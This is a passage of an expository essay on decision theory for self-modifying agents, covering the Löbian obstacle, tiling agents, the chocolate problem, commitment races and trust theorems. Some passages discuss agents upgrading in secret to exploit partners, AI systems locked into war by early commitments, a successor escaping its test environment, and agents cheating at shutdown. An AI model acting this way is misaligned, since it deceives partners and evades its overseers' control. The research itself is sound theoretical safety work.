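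Some causal agents have no reason to rewrite themselves. Suppose the members of a large population cooperate because they assume that nearly everyone reasons as they do. A single undetected causal agent among them gets 3 points per game, while the others get 2 from each other. If it adopted their reasoning, it would get one point less per game.

### An agent that can run its predictor

The second kind of improvement makes the agent's computer faster without changing its decision theory. Gary Drescher posed this problem, called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and how much computing power the agent has, and it reasons from those facts rather than running the agent. The agent is updateless about what it observes, but it treats the results of its own calculations as fixed.

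1. Before the upgrade, the agent can't work out what the predictor has done. It knows only that the predictor is reliable, so it expects a full box if it one-boxes and an empty one if it two-boxes. It takes one box. The predictor foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
2. After the upgrade, the agent can run the predictor's entire calculation and learn the prediction before choosing.
3. If it learns that the box is full, taking both boxes gives it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it learns that the box is empty, taking both gives it $1,000 instead of nothing. Either way, it takes both.
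4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without knowing what the agent's simulation will show, because the agent takes both boxes in either case. It leaves the opaque box empty.
5. The agent runs the predictor, correctly finds that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The upgrade has cost the agent $999,000, although neither side has made a false prediction. The box is empty because of what the agent does with its simulations. An agent with an equally fast computer that reliably left the thousand behind would find the box full. That is the reply to a sceptic who says the agent did nothing wrong, since nobody can get a million out of an empty box.

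In Vladimir Slepnev's formal version, both sides search for proofs. The predictor uses stronger axioms but can check only proofs up to a certain length, while the agent uses weaker axioms and can search for much longer. The agent two-boxes and finds the box empty. If they swap methods, the agent one-boxes and gets the million, because the stronger axioms let it prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound, and therefore that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes. Extra computing power lets an agent find out the prediction, but doesn't by itself give the agent grounds for treating the prediction as a consequence of its own choice.

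Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's examples, in which a human plays against an agent that can simulate humans perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows how well the agent can predict and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. An agent that could not predict the 9 would have been much harder to exploit.

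Ordinary information can undermine cooperation just as computing power can. Oesterheld imagines twenty people who each choose between giving every other player $2 and keeping $5. Each gets $38 if they all give and $5 if none do. They reason alike, so they are inclined to give. Then a postal worker with an almost perfect record tells each of them that nearly all the others will keep the money. A player who believes this can no longer take their own choice as a sign of what the others will do, so they keep the money too. They would also have kept it if the postal worker had said that everyone else was giving. The news would have done no harm if they had committed themselves to giving before they heard it.

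### The original against its faster twin

The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two identical agents cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does, and they get 2 points each. Then one upgrades itself so that it can simulate the other before choosing its own move. Whatever move it predicts, defecting gives it one point more than cooperating, so it will defect. The original knows about the upgrade and can follow this argument, so it expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and defects. The improved agent predicts this and also defects, so they get 1 each instead of 2.

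The simulating program described earlier also runs its partner, but it gets cooperation because it copies the move it finds, whereas the improved agent looks for the best reply. The table compares four policies the improved agent could follow, assuming that the original can foresee the policy and chooses whatever is best for itself.

| What the improved agent does after running the original | The original's move | Improved agent gets | Original gets |
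|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defects | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the original's move | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Does the opposite of the original's move | Defects | 0 | 3 |

Copying is the best of the four options, but it requires the improved agent to cooperate when it sees that the original will cooperate, even though defecting would get it 3, one point more. Updatelessness matters here, though it didn't between ordinary twins, because the improved agent now learns what the original will do before choosing its own move.

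The argument also assumes that the original knows about the upgrade. If it doesn't, it cooperates and gets 0 while the improved agent gets 3. If the original finds out with probability *r*, an improved agent that always defects can expect 3 − 2*r*, which is more than 2 when *r* is less than 1/2. An agent that can upgrade in secret therefore has an incentive to do so, and its partners have reason to suspect it of upgrading even when it hasn't.

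### Choosing the policy before using the new power

A natural repair is for the agent to decide, before it runs a simulation, how it will use the result. Demski (2017) develops this idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to what it has learned.

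In Drescher's problem, the agent has not yet worked out the prediction at the early stage, so one-boxing still looks like a way to get a full box. It adopts the policy of taking one box whatever it later learns. The predictor can foresee this and fills the box. Even if the agent then runs the predictor and learns that the million is there, it leaves the thousand. The agent could also decline to run the predictor, provided the predictor could foresee that. But then it could not copy a partner's move, as it needs to do against its original in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

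Demski also calls the method "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight. The difficulty is choosing when to fix the policy. If the agent does so too early, its probabilities are nearly chaotic, and it may commit to something foolish because it doesn't yet understand the payoffs. If it waits too long, it may already have worked out the prediction. It also can't always tell in advance which calculations to put off, since mathematics done for another purpose might reveal what a partner will do. *Predictable Exploration* considers using several stages, each deciding how the next will decide, but this leaves open which stage is the earliest that should be given that power.

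An obvious option for a self-improving agent is to choose its policy just before the upgrade and have the improved version carry it out. Old partners would find this reassuring, because the original is the agent they know. But the improved agent would then have to follow the judgement of a less capable one in exactly the situations where its own might be better.

### The pressure to commit first

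The improved agent could do better than copying by committing to defect if the original defects, and to cooperate only 51% of the time if the original cooperates. The original would then get 1.02 on average from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would cooperate, and the improved agent would get 2.49 on average. The original could prevent this by committing first to defect against anyone who offers less than full cooperation, and the improved agent's best reply would then be to copy. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other starts to think. If both make greedy commitments without knowing about the other's, they may both defect and get 1 each.

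In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about consequences will often be in this position. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. If both do so at the same time, they crash. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so such agents have a strong incentive to do it as soon as possible.

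Here too, the player who moves first is the one whose commitment the other takes into account when deciding, regardless of clock time. The human who wrote 9 in effect moved first, because the agent took the 9 into account and the human did not wait to learn the agent's number. A more powerful predictor learns more about its partners' commitments before making its own, so it can end up moving second against weaker opponents.

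Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to choose sensible commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before they have thought long enough to see the danger. In the post's example, two advanced AI systems each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. They have adopted slightly different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. People do not often fight over such things, but they also find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas a program can do so by changing its code. Kokotajlo does not claim that such disasters are likely by default, but admits to having once resolved to be updateless from then on, and to being glad now that the resolution could not bind.

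Updatelessness doesn't settle which agent should give way. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski notes that an updateless agent has an advantage over agents that respond to whatever they learn, since it can bully them or commit to ignoring their threats. But updateless decision theory makes clear sense only for a single agent, and extending it to several raises problems that policy selection does not solve.

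Agents could agree on a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each could withdraw after seeing what the others had promised, but they might then race to act when the delay ends. Waiting also has risks. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, concerns changes to how agents bargain that would leave none of them worse off. It warns that agents might lose the chance to make some of these changes by committing too late, and it lists the assumptions that affect the timing among its open questions.

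## An agent deciding whether to accept its own successor

An agent that plans to improve itself has to rely on the improved version before any outside partner does. Like a player in a program game, it reads another agent's code and decides how to respond. But instead of making one move, it hands all its later decisions to the successor, which may create a successor of its own. The original therefore has to consider the whole line of successors.

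Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They wanted agents that would approve building very similar agents, which would approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design, an agent that acts only on proofs, doesn't do this, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

### Why an agent that needs proofs can approve only weaker successors

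Suppose an agent takes an action if and only if a formal system *T* proves that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule but has more memory and a faster computer. *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, a 2013 interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how the agent might hope to reason. The successor will act only when it has a proof that the action is safe, so whatever it does will be safe. The programmers would accept this argument, since they chose *T* because they trust its proofs. But the agent can't prove the step from "*T* proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe".

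Löb's theorem shows why. Let S be the statement that a particular action is safe, and let □S now mean that *T* proves S. The successor takes the action exactly when □S holds. To show that the successor will take the action only if it is safe, the agent needs *T* ⊢ (□S → S). By Löb's theorem, *T* then proves S. Approving the successor in general would require this for every action, including disastrous ones, so *T* would have to prove that disastrous actions are safe. If everything *T* proves is true, it can't prove this, so the agent can't approve the successor.

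An agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker proof system than its own. Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012) describes a sequence of increasingly strong systems. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, and each PA(*n* + 1) adds to PA(*n*) the assumption that whatever PA(*n*) proves is true. The agent AI(*n*) acts on proofs in PA(*n*). AI(7) can approve AI(6) because PA(7) includes the assumption that whatever PA(6) proves is true, but it can't approve another AI(7).

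Fallenstein used a game to show how this limits an agent. The player starts with one point, and an adversary called Professor Quirrell shows the player a program. The player can take the winnings and stop, self-destruct, or double the score. After a doubling, Quirrell shows another program, and the program from the previous round chooses the next move. Doubling is therefore safe only if the program shown will never self-destruct or pass control to one that might. If AI(7) is in control and Quirrell offers AI(6), then AI(5), and so on, the score doubles seven times and reaches 128 points. AI(0) is then in control, and it can't approve even another AI(0). An agent that could approve its equals would keep doubling as long as Quirrell offered them.

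Each successor in this sequence is weaker only in how much mathematics it relies on. AI(6) may run on a much faster computer than AI(7), so successive agents can become more capable for a while. But each handover lowers the level by one, so the levels eventually run out.

An agent could get around the obstacle by working out everything its successor will do and checking each action itself. In the discussion of Fallenstein's post, Yudkowsky pointed out that a parent able to do this can't have a child smarter than itself. The difficult case is a child with more memory and faster processors, which the parent has to trust in general, without knowing its particular choices. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) similarly distinguishes accepting another agent's judgement about one action from delegating action altogether. Delegation requires much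 more, because the first agent has to vouch for every judgement the other might make. The paper's simplest remedy is to let the second agent think but not act, as a theorem-proving assistant. The first agent keeps control, so the assistant isn't really a successor.

A more drastic repair is to change the logic itself. Proofs of Löb's theorem assume three things about an agent: it can prove every theorem of its logic; if it can prove an implication and its premise, it can prove the conclusion; and if it can prove something, it can prove that it can prove it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief make the same assumptions, and so become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own knowledge or beliefs. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge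 and belief.

Real agents may never need literal proofs of safety, and Fallenstein didn't expect them to. The argument for studying proofs was that a self-improving AI might rewrite itself billions of times. A billion rewrites have at least a 99% chance of all preserving its goals if each has at most a one in 100 billion chance of going wrong. Fallenstein knew of no way other than proof to be that confident about a system too advanced to test. Demski credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason with probabilities, though Fallenstein suspected that simple versions of such reasoning would meet similar limits.

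### The chocolate problem

In June 2017, Vladimir Slepnev reduced the question to a small puzzle in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program X one of two questions:

- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of a program Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every successor it accepts, every successor those successors accept, and so on without end. Otherwise X is a loser. Slepnev gives the programs an oracle that correctly reports whether PA proves a given statement, so they never have to search for proofs.

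All of Slepnev's programs accept chocolate and differ only in which successors they accept. The first accepts none. It is certainly a winner but can never improve. The second accepts only exact copies of itself. It is also a winner, but it has CliqueBot's weakness, since it rejects a successor that differs by a single added comment.

The third program, X, accepts Y if PA proves that Y is a winner. Provided PA proves only truths, everything X accepts is a winner, so X is a winner too. But X refuses its own copy, because PA cannot prove that X is a winner. Suppose it could, and let N be a program that refuses chocolate. PA can prove from X's code that X accepts N if there is a proof that N is a winner. A winner accepts only winners, so PA could conclude that if there is a proof that N is a winner, then N is a winner. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that N is a winner, which is false.

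### A rule that accepts everything

Löb's theorem helps FairBot, so Slepnev tried the same approach here. The fourth program, X, accepts Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This looks promising. X accepts its own copy, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivially true, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

It also accepts every loser. For any program Y, let C be the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner".

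1. X accepts Y exactly when □C holds. This comes from X's code.
2. If X accepts Y, then C is true, because a winner accepts only winners.
3. PA can follow both steps, so PA ⊢ (□C → C).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ C, and X accepts Y.

The argument uses no facts about Y, so it works even if Y refuses chocolate. In that case, PA still hasn't proved anything false. X is a loser because it has accepted a program that refuses chocolate, so the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" is true only because its first half is false.

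FairBot avoids this outcome because its proofs affect what both players do. When PA proves that two FairBots will cooperate, each finds the proof and cooperates. In the chocolate problem, a proof about Y affects only whether X accepts Y, and Y refuses chocolate either way.

### Counting the steps to a loss

Slepnev's fifth program still compares X and Y but counts how soon each could lose, where a step is a handover rather than a step of computation. Saying no to chocolate is losing in one step, accepting a program that says no is losing in two, accepting a program that accepts such a program is losing in three, and so on.

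```
X(question):
    if the question is about chocolate:
        say yes
    if the question is about a program Y:
        accept Y if PA proves "for every n, if X can't lose
        in n steps, then Y can't lose in n steps"
```

X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X can. Slepnev proves by induction on the number of steps that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, because its code accepts chocolate. If PA proves only truths, then no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, since that would require accepting a successor that can lose in one. By the same reasoning, no Y that X accepts can lose in two steps, so X can't lose in three, and so on.

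X accepts its own copy, because the copy can't lose in fewer steps than X, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Unlike the fourth program, X doesn't accept everything, because the step count blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. If X accepts Y and X can't lose in *n* + 1 steps, it follows only that Y can't lose in *n* steps, but Löb's theorem would need the same number on both sides. X rejects a program that refuses chocolate, because that program loses in one step and X doesn't.

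X also accepts a copy of itself with an added comment. Let X′ be this copy, which follows the same rule but refers to its own text instead of X's. If PA proved that X and X′ can lose in exactly the same numbers of steps, then any comparison with X would succeed exactly when the same comparison with X′ did. The two would then accept the same successors, and so could lose in the same numbers of steps. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that X and X′ are equivalent in this sense, and X accepts X′.

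Slepnev noted that the first three programs correspond to strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma with visible source code, and that the last two apply proof-based cooperation.

| X accepts Y if | Counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Accepts its copy | Accepts its copy with an added comment | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always defecting | No | No | Yes |
| Y's code is the same as X's | Cooperating with exact copies | Yes | No | Yes |
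| PA proves that Y is a winner | Simulating the opponent | No | No | Yes |
| PA proves "if X is a winner, Y is a winner" | Proof-based cooperation, applied naively | Yes | Yes | No |
| PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Proof-based cooperation, with a step count | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fallenstein had already tried a kind of countdown in 2012, in which an agent accepts a rewrite if it can prove that the rewrite is safe for *K* steps, where *K* is an unspecified number. When the agent learns that its successor has proved something about *K*, it may conclude the same thing about *K* − 1. A successor that accepts only programs safe for *K* − 1 steps is itself safe for *K* steps, so the agent can accept it. A reader found a gap in the original proof, and Fallenstein later posted a corrected attempt.

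### A successor that takes no new liberties

Wei Dai, who had introduced updateless decision theory, suggested another rule to Slepnev by email. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and that X would also accept every successor Y accepts. This rule needs no step count. If X accepts Y and Y accepts Z, X would also accept Z, and the same holds for every later successor. Everything X accepts says yes to chocolate, so every successor in the line does. X also accepts its own copy, which accepts the same successors as X.

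Wei Dai had earlier offered a similar solution to Fallenstein's game. Fallenstein thought it "rather limiting" for an agent that wants a better successor to insist that the successor do nothing the agent wouldn't do. This requirement can block an improvement. Let Checker be a program that asks the oracle whether PA is consistent, says yes to chocolate if it is, and accepts no successors. Checker is a winner, but PA can't prove that Checker will say yes, since that would mean proving PA's own consistency. Wei Dai's program therefore rejects Checker. An improved version that used PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, would correctly accept Checker, but the original rejects this improved version because it would accept a successor that the original wouldn't.

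Slepnev found a program that the step-counting rule accepts and Wei Dai's rule rejects, but left it as a puzzle for readers. One answer is a program that says yes to chocolate and accepts only Checker. It can lose only if PA is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, so the step-counting program would accept a program that refuses chocolate and lose in two steps. PA can therefore prove that the new program loses no sooner than the step-counting program, so the step-counting rule accepts it. Wei Dai's rule rejects it because it accepts Checker.

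The step-counting program also rejects Checker when someone offers it directly, because PA can't prove that Checker won't lose in one step. So the step-counting program will hand control to a program that accepts Checker, though it would have refused Checker itself. This is harmless because Checker is a winner, but a step-counting agent can't expect its successors to make the same choices it would.

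### A proof at every handover

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor returned to the chocolate problem and the program that refuses its own copy. Payor argues that the program fails because it looks for one proof, of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length will be reliable. It only needs to prove that whenever a new successor appears, there will be a proof at that time that the successor is safe.

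Payor defines a good program partly by which programs it accepts. X is good if it says yes to chocolate and, for every program Y that it accepts, *T* proves that Y is good. The definition refers to itself, but only inside a statement about what *T* proves, and logicians can construct such definitions by quining. Payor's program says yes to chocolate and accepts Y if *T* proves that Y is good.

The second half of the definition is what lets the program accept itself. To show that it is good, *T* has to prove, for every Y:

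□(Y is good) → □(Y is good)

The left side is the condition on which the program accepts Y, and the right side is what the definition requires of every accepted successor. The two sides are identical, so the proof is trivial and the program accepts its own copy. For the program that required proofs of winning, the corresponding statement was □(Y is a winner) → Y is a winner. Löb's theorem caused trouble there because the right side had no box.

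Payor's program has not proved that *T* is reliable, so whoever decides to run it must assume this. If *T* proves only truths, any successor the program accepts is good. That successor says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that *T* proves are good, so those programs say yes too. The same reasoning applies to each later handover, so every later successor says yes.

Payor sketches proofs that the new program accepts the old program and everything it accepted. The old program doesn't accept the new one, because it would need a proof that the new one is a winner. If *T* were inconsistent, the new program would accept successors that refuse chocolate, so proving that it is a winner would also prove that *T* is consistent, which can't be done in *T*. An agent built on the old rule could therefore never adopt the repair by its own standards, and its designers would have to make the change.

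The repaired program still rejects some harmless successors. Payor's example is a successor that accepts Y if *T* proves that *T* proves that Y is good. For the repaired program to accept this successor, *T* would have to prove that whenever *T* proves that a proof of Y's goodness exists, such a proof does exist. If Y refuses chocolate, a proof that Y is good would make *T* inconsistent, so *T* would have to prove that if it proves its own inconsistency, it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then prove its own inconsistency, which a reliable *T* doesn't do.

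The agent also rejects a successor that uses the same rule with a stronger system, *T* plus the assumption that *T* is consistent. To accept it, the agent would need a proof in *T* that if *T* is consistent, the stronger system is too. The stronger system could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. So the agent can approve an endless sequence of successors with faster computers, but not one that relies on slightly more mathematics. Payor calls the method brittle and says it doesn't let the program trust its own theory.

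One commenter thought the problem was worse. Self-referential definitions like Payor's usually have many solutions, so there might be infinitely many versions of "good". An agent would then trust its exact copies but not agents that used a different version, much as CliqueBots defect against programs with different text. The commenter later withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem shows that all the versions are equivalent. If *T* proved that two versions, good₁ and good₂, always agree, it would prove a program good₁ exactly when it proved that program good₂. Each definition depends only on the answer about chocolate and on such proofs, so the two versions really would agree. *T* can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that they agree.

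Payor credits the idea to a comment that someone called Giles made 13 years earlier. A comment from that time under Fallenstein's post defines a program as "quasi-safe" if it doesn't self-destruct at once, PA proves that it won't after one step, PA proves that PA proves that it won't after two, and so on. The commenter expected a program that accepted only provably quasi-safe programs to be quasi-safe itself.

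### Whether cooperation and self-modification are one problem

Slepnev's *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argues that cooperating with others and modifying oneself safely are the same problem. An agent can sometimes work out what each of its choices will lead to, as when it decides whether to eat chocolate. In Slepnev's view, the result of cooperation or self-modification also depends on what another agent does, and an agent can't fully understand another that is as powerful and complex as itself. An agent that insists on fully understanding its successors must therefore make each one weaker than the last.

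He concludes that an agent might as well judge a proposed rewrite of itself with the same code it uses to judge opponents in games. A good theory of cooperation would then also be a theory of stable self-modification, and neither problem could be much easier than the other.

Yudkowsky's objection to copy-only rules supports this view. He and Herreshoff had considered designs that recognise their own code, but these treated self-modification differently from acting on the world. An agent with such a rule could accept an exact copy of itself as its next version, but could not approve an identical copy that it built out of transistors. A test that ignores the other agent's origin would avoid this arbitrary distinction.

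The evidence from the chocolate problem itself is more mixed. Two of its programs behave very much like their counterparts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But Slepnev's first attempt to transfer proof-based cooperation produced a program that accepts everything, and fixing it required a step count, which FairBot doesn't have. FairBot's partner responds to FairBot, whereas a successor doesn't respond to its predecessor's reasons for accepting it. Slepnev asked readers what the right analogy was and how far it could extend.

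Deciding whether to accept a successor also requires different information from deciding whether to cooperate. FairBot needs to know only that its partner will cooperate in this game. That partner could still be a terrible successor, since it might cooperate with FairBot and refuse every piece of chocolate. A good successor can also be a bad partner. An agent that cares only about its own score might hand over to a faster version that would keep collecting points for it, but the faster version might defect if the two played each other for separate scores.

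Commenters on Slepnev's post raised the more practical point that an agent knows what goals it gave its successor, whereas a stranger may lie about its goals and show fake source code. A more capable stranger will be better at faking the code. Another commenter added that a software agent can build its successor inside a virtual machine and examine it there. These differences matter less in the theory of program games, where the computer runs exactly the text that the players read. Outside that theory, an agent has much better reason to believe it has the right code when it wrote the code itself.

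However, having the right code doesn't tell the agent everything the code will do, and the Löbian obstacle arises even when the agent has read every line. Testing can't settle the matter either. In MIRI's interview, Fallenstein explained that an early AI has to ask how a rewrite will behave after it has become vastly more capable and spread through the solar system, which the early AI can't simulate without already having those resources. Commenters on Slepnev's post also warned that a superior successor might break out of its test environment. Starting it with no memories of the outside world would make this less likely, but most of the values an agent would want to pass on concern that world.

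Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a general limit on such checks. They consider a gate, meaning any program that reads a proposed update and always finishes by accepting or rejecting it. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain test input, and 0 otherwise. The current agent scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because the update is no better than the current agent if accepted and better if rejected. Even a gate that makes random choices will, for some update, be right with a probability of less than two-thirds.

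A stranger who knew how the gate works could submit an update of this kind. An agent that writes its own successor has no reason to do this, unless the process that generates its proposals has learned what gets past the gate. Moser and colleagues say this already happens routinely. The agent's successor may then be as hard to judge as a stranger's program. But the theorem rules out only a gate that makes neither kind of mistake, and every winning program in the chocolate problem avoids the limit by rejecting some good successors.

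Moser and colleagues also show that a gate with a time limit for each test and a finite list of candidates can judge correctly by running every candidate and accepting one that scores higher than the current agent. But this guarantees only a higher score within the time limit. They construct a series of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls, so an agent that checks each successor carefully may still get worse with each update.

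Two agents could in principle get around the problem of fake code by building a successor together. One participant in the discussion of Slepnev's post proposed that they agree on a design for a new agent, build it where both can watch, gradually transfer everything they own to it and then shut down. Neither would have to prove that its own code was genuine, since both would see the new agent's code as they built it. Deciding whether to cooperate with a stranger would then mean deciding whether to accept a successor, as Slepnev's thesis suggests. But both agents would still have to approve a successor at least as capable as themselves. Another participant objected that either agent might cheat when it was time to shut down, and the proposer answered only that an AI could devise a very secure process.

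## Theorems on when an agent trusts its later self

An agent that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor as strong as itself, but agents that weigh probabilities do not face that obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, March 2025) sketches proofs that some such agents would not interfere with their later selves. Every theorem in the paper assumes, in some form, that only the agent's behaviour affects how well it does. That assumption can fail when the agent's partners read its source code.

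### Trust as having no wish to modify

The paper distinguishes an agent at one moment, when it makes a single decision, from an agent over time, which is a collection of such moments under one identity. An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available, so an agent might decline every rewrite it could write today and still accept a better one tomorrow.

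A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later ones even when the available modifications could remove those properties. Demski and colleagues do not expect any single property to tile by itself. Whether an agent keeps a safety rule depends on how it makes decisions, so its way of deciding has to tile too. Causal decision theory does not tile, because it can recommend its own replacement.

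The definition also applies between separate agents. A person trusts an AI system in this sense if they have no reason to want it to decide differently. An AI system trusts a person if it is content to let them act, even when they are about to modify it or shut it down.

Cooperation does not require this kind of trust. PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate and get 2 points each, but PrudentBot would get 3 if its owner could rewrite FairBot as CooperateBot. So the owner has a reason to modify a reliable partner. Versions of one agent can trust each other more easily because they usually want the same thing.

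### Why probabilities avoid the Löbian obstacle

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. The counterpart of the theorem would be that an agent that can prove "if I give P a probability of at least 90%, then P is true" can also prove P.

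Let P be 0 = 1. The agent can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that it gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability of more than 99%. It can also prove that its probabilities for a statement and its denial add up to 100%, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability of less than 1%. This makes the "if" part of the quoted sentence provably false, so the whole sentence is provable. But a consistent agent can't prove 0 = 1, so the counterpart theorem fails. The same argument doesn't work for Peano arithmetic, because it can't prove its own consistency.

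In exchange, the agent has to be very slightly unsure of its own probabilities. If it assigns a statement a probability of 90%, it can be certain that this probability is above 89.9%, or above 89.99%, but not that it is at least 90%. Without this uncertainty, the usual proof of Löb's theorem would work and the agent would contradict itself. The margin can be as small as we like, so it reduces trust between equally strong agents only slightly.

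Removing an obstacle does not show that an agent will trust its successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 announcement of the kind of logic Armstrong was discussing, said that researchers still needed a version that a computer could run and a worked account of a self-modifying agent using it.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an early attempt at a positive result from 2018, argues that an agent that maximises expected utility will keep choosing successors of the same kind if its environment is fair and it can work out what any rival policy would do next. The second condition matters if, for example, an environment rewards the agent for doing the hamster dance and the agent only half remembers the steps. If another policy knows them, the agent has a reason to turn itself into that policy, unless it can calculate the policy's next move and copy it without changing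 itself.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

*Understanding Trust* uses Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai's original version is now called UDT 1.0, and a 2010 correction produced UDT 1.1. In the notation used here, *π* is the agent's policy, *o* is an observation and *u* is the agent's utility. E is an expected value under the agent's original beliefs, before it learns *o*, and "argmax" gives the option with the highest value.

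UDT 1.0: *π*(*o*) = argmaxₐ E(*u* | *π*(*o*) = *a*)

UDT 1.1: *π* = argmaxᵨ E(*u* | *π* = *ρ*)

UDT 1.0 chooses an action *a* for one observation at a time, while UDT 1.1 compares whole policies *ρ*, each of which specifies a response to every possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, notes that UDT 1.1 can do all its calculation before it receives any input and then look up the answer. Quining lets both formulas refer to the policy they define.

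The two versions differ in a game with two buttons. Someone asks the agent to press red or green, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. It remembers these rules throughout.

UDT 1.0 may press red. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that its other press is green, regardless of which button it presses now, then green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. Green is better only when that chance exceeds one in three. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times. UDT 1.0 can fail here only because it can tell the two requests apart. If they looked identical, it would have to respond to both in the same way, and it would choose green.

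An agent in this position has a reason to modify itself. Suppose that at the first request it could press green and also rewire itself to press green at the second. That would be worth $10, compared with $4 for pressing red and $2 for pressing green without rewiring. The agent would choose to do this, so it does not trust its later self, even though both want the same money.

### Policy Fairness and the theorem for UDT 1.1

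For each self-modifying action, Demski and colleagues imagine an ordinary action that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. They then convert any policy that includes self-modification by replacing each self-modifying action with its pretence, and the later responses it would have changed with the changed ones. If the new responses include further self-modifications, they repeat the process until none remain. The resulting "effective policy" produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The paper assumes that the process always ends and gives a single policy.

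Policy Fairness is the assumption that two policies have the same expected utility whenever their effective policies are the same. Given this assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that modifies itself:

1. Take any self-modifying policy.
2. Its effective policy behaves in the same way and contains no self-modification.
3. By Policy Fairness, the two have the same expected utility.
4. So for every self-modifying policy, some policy without self-modification is equally good.

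Informally, whatever the agent could gain by rewriting itself, it could also gain by acting as the rewritten agent would. The theorem doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent, and the paper's definition of trust allows it.

Some assumption of this sort is necessary, since an environment could otherwise penalize agents simply for staying the same. Everitt and colleagues use a similar assumption, "modification independence", under which neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe next depend on its self-modifications. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are fairly secure. They found that the option to self-modify is harmless for perfectly rational agents. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) keeps the assumption but shows that this option can harm agents whose rationality is limited.

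Demski and colleagues call their theorem "not very satisfying". UDT 1.1 chooses its responses to everything in one enormous calculation, which leaves no decisions for later, so the earlier self doesn't need to trust a later one. Powerful agents can't realistically be built that way, because they have to do some new thinking when a situation arises.

### Trusting choices that one cannot predict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper had already proposed the Vingean Principle, under which a tiling result has to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. The agent has to base its trust on general properties of the successor, such as how it makes decisions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes how hard this can be. A much more intelligent successor will face situations that the original could not understand, and may have to serve goals that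 it can see are inconsistent. It could make mistakes in either case without being malicious.

UDT 1.0 fits the principle better, since it makes each decision only after the observation arrives. But it also gets stuck in cases like the button game, so the theorem needs a further assumption, Policy Coordination. This assumption holds if, whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. The button game violates this because pressing green twice is the best policy, but each green press looks worse than red.

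With Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one, and so takes it.
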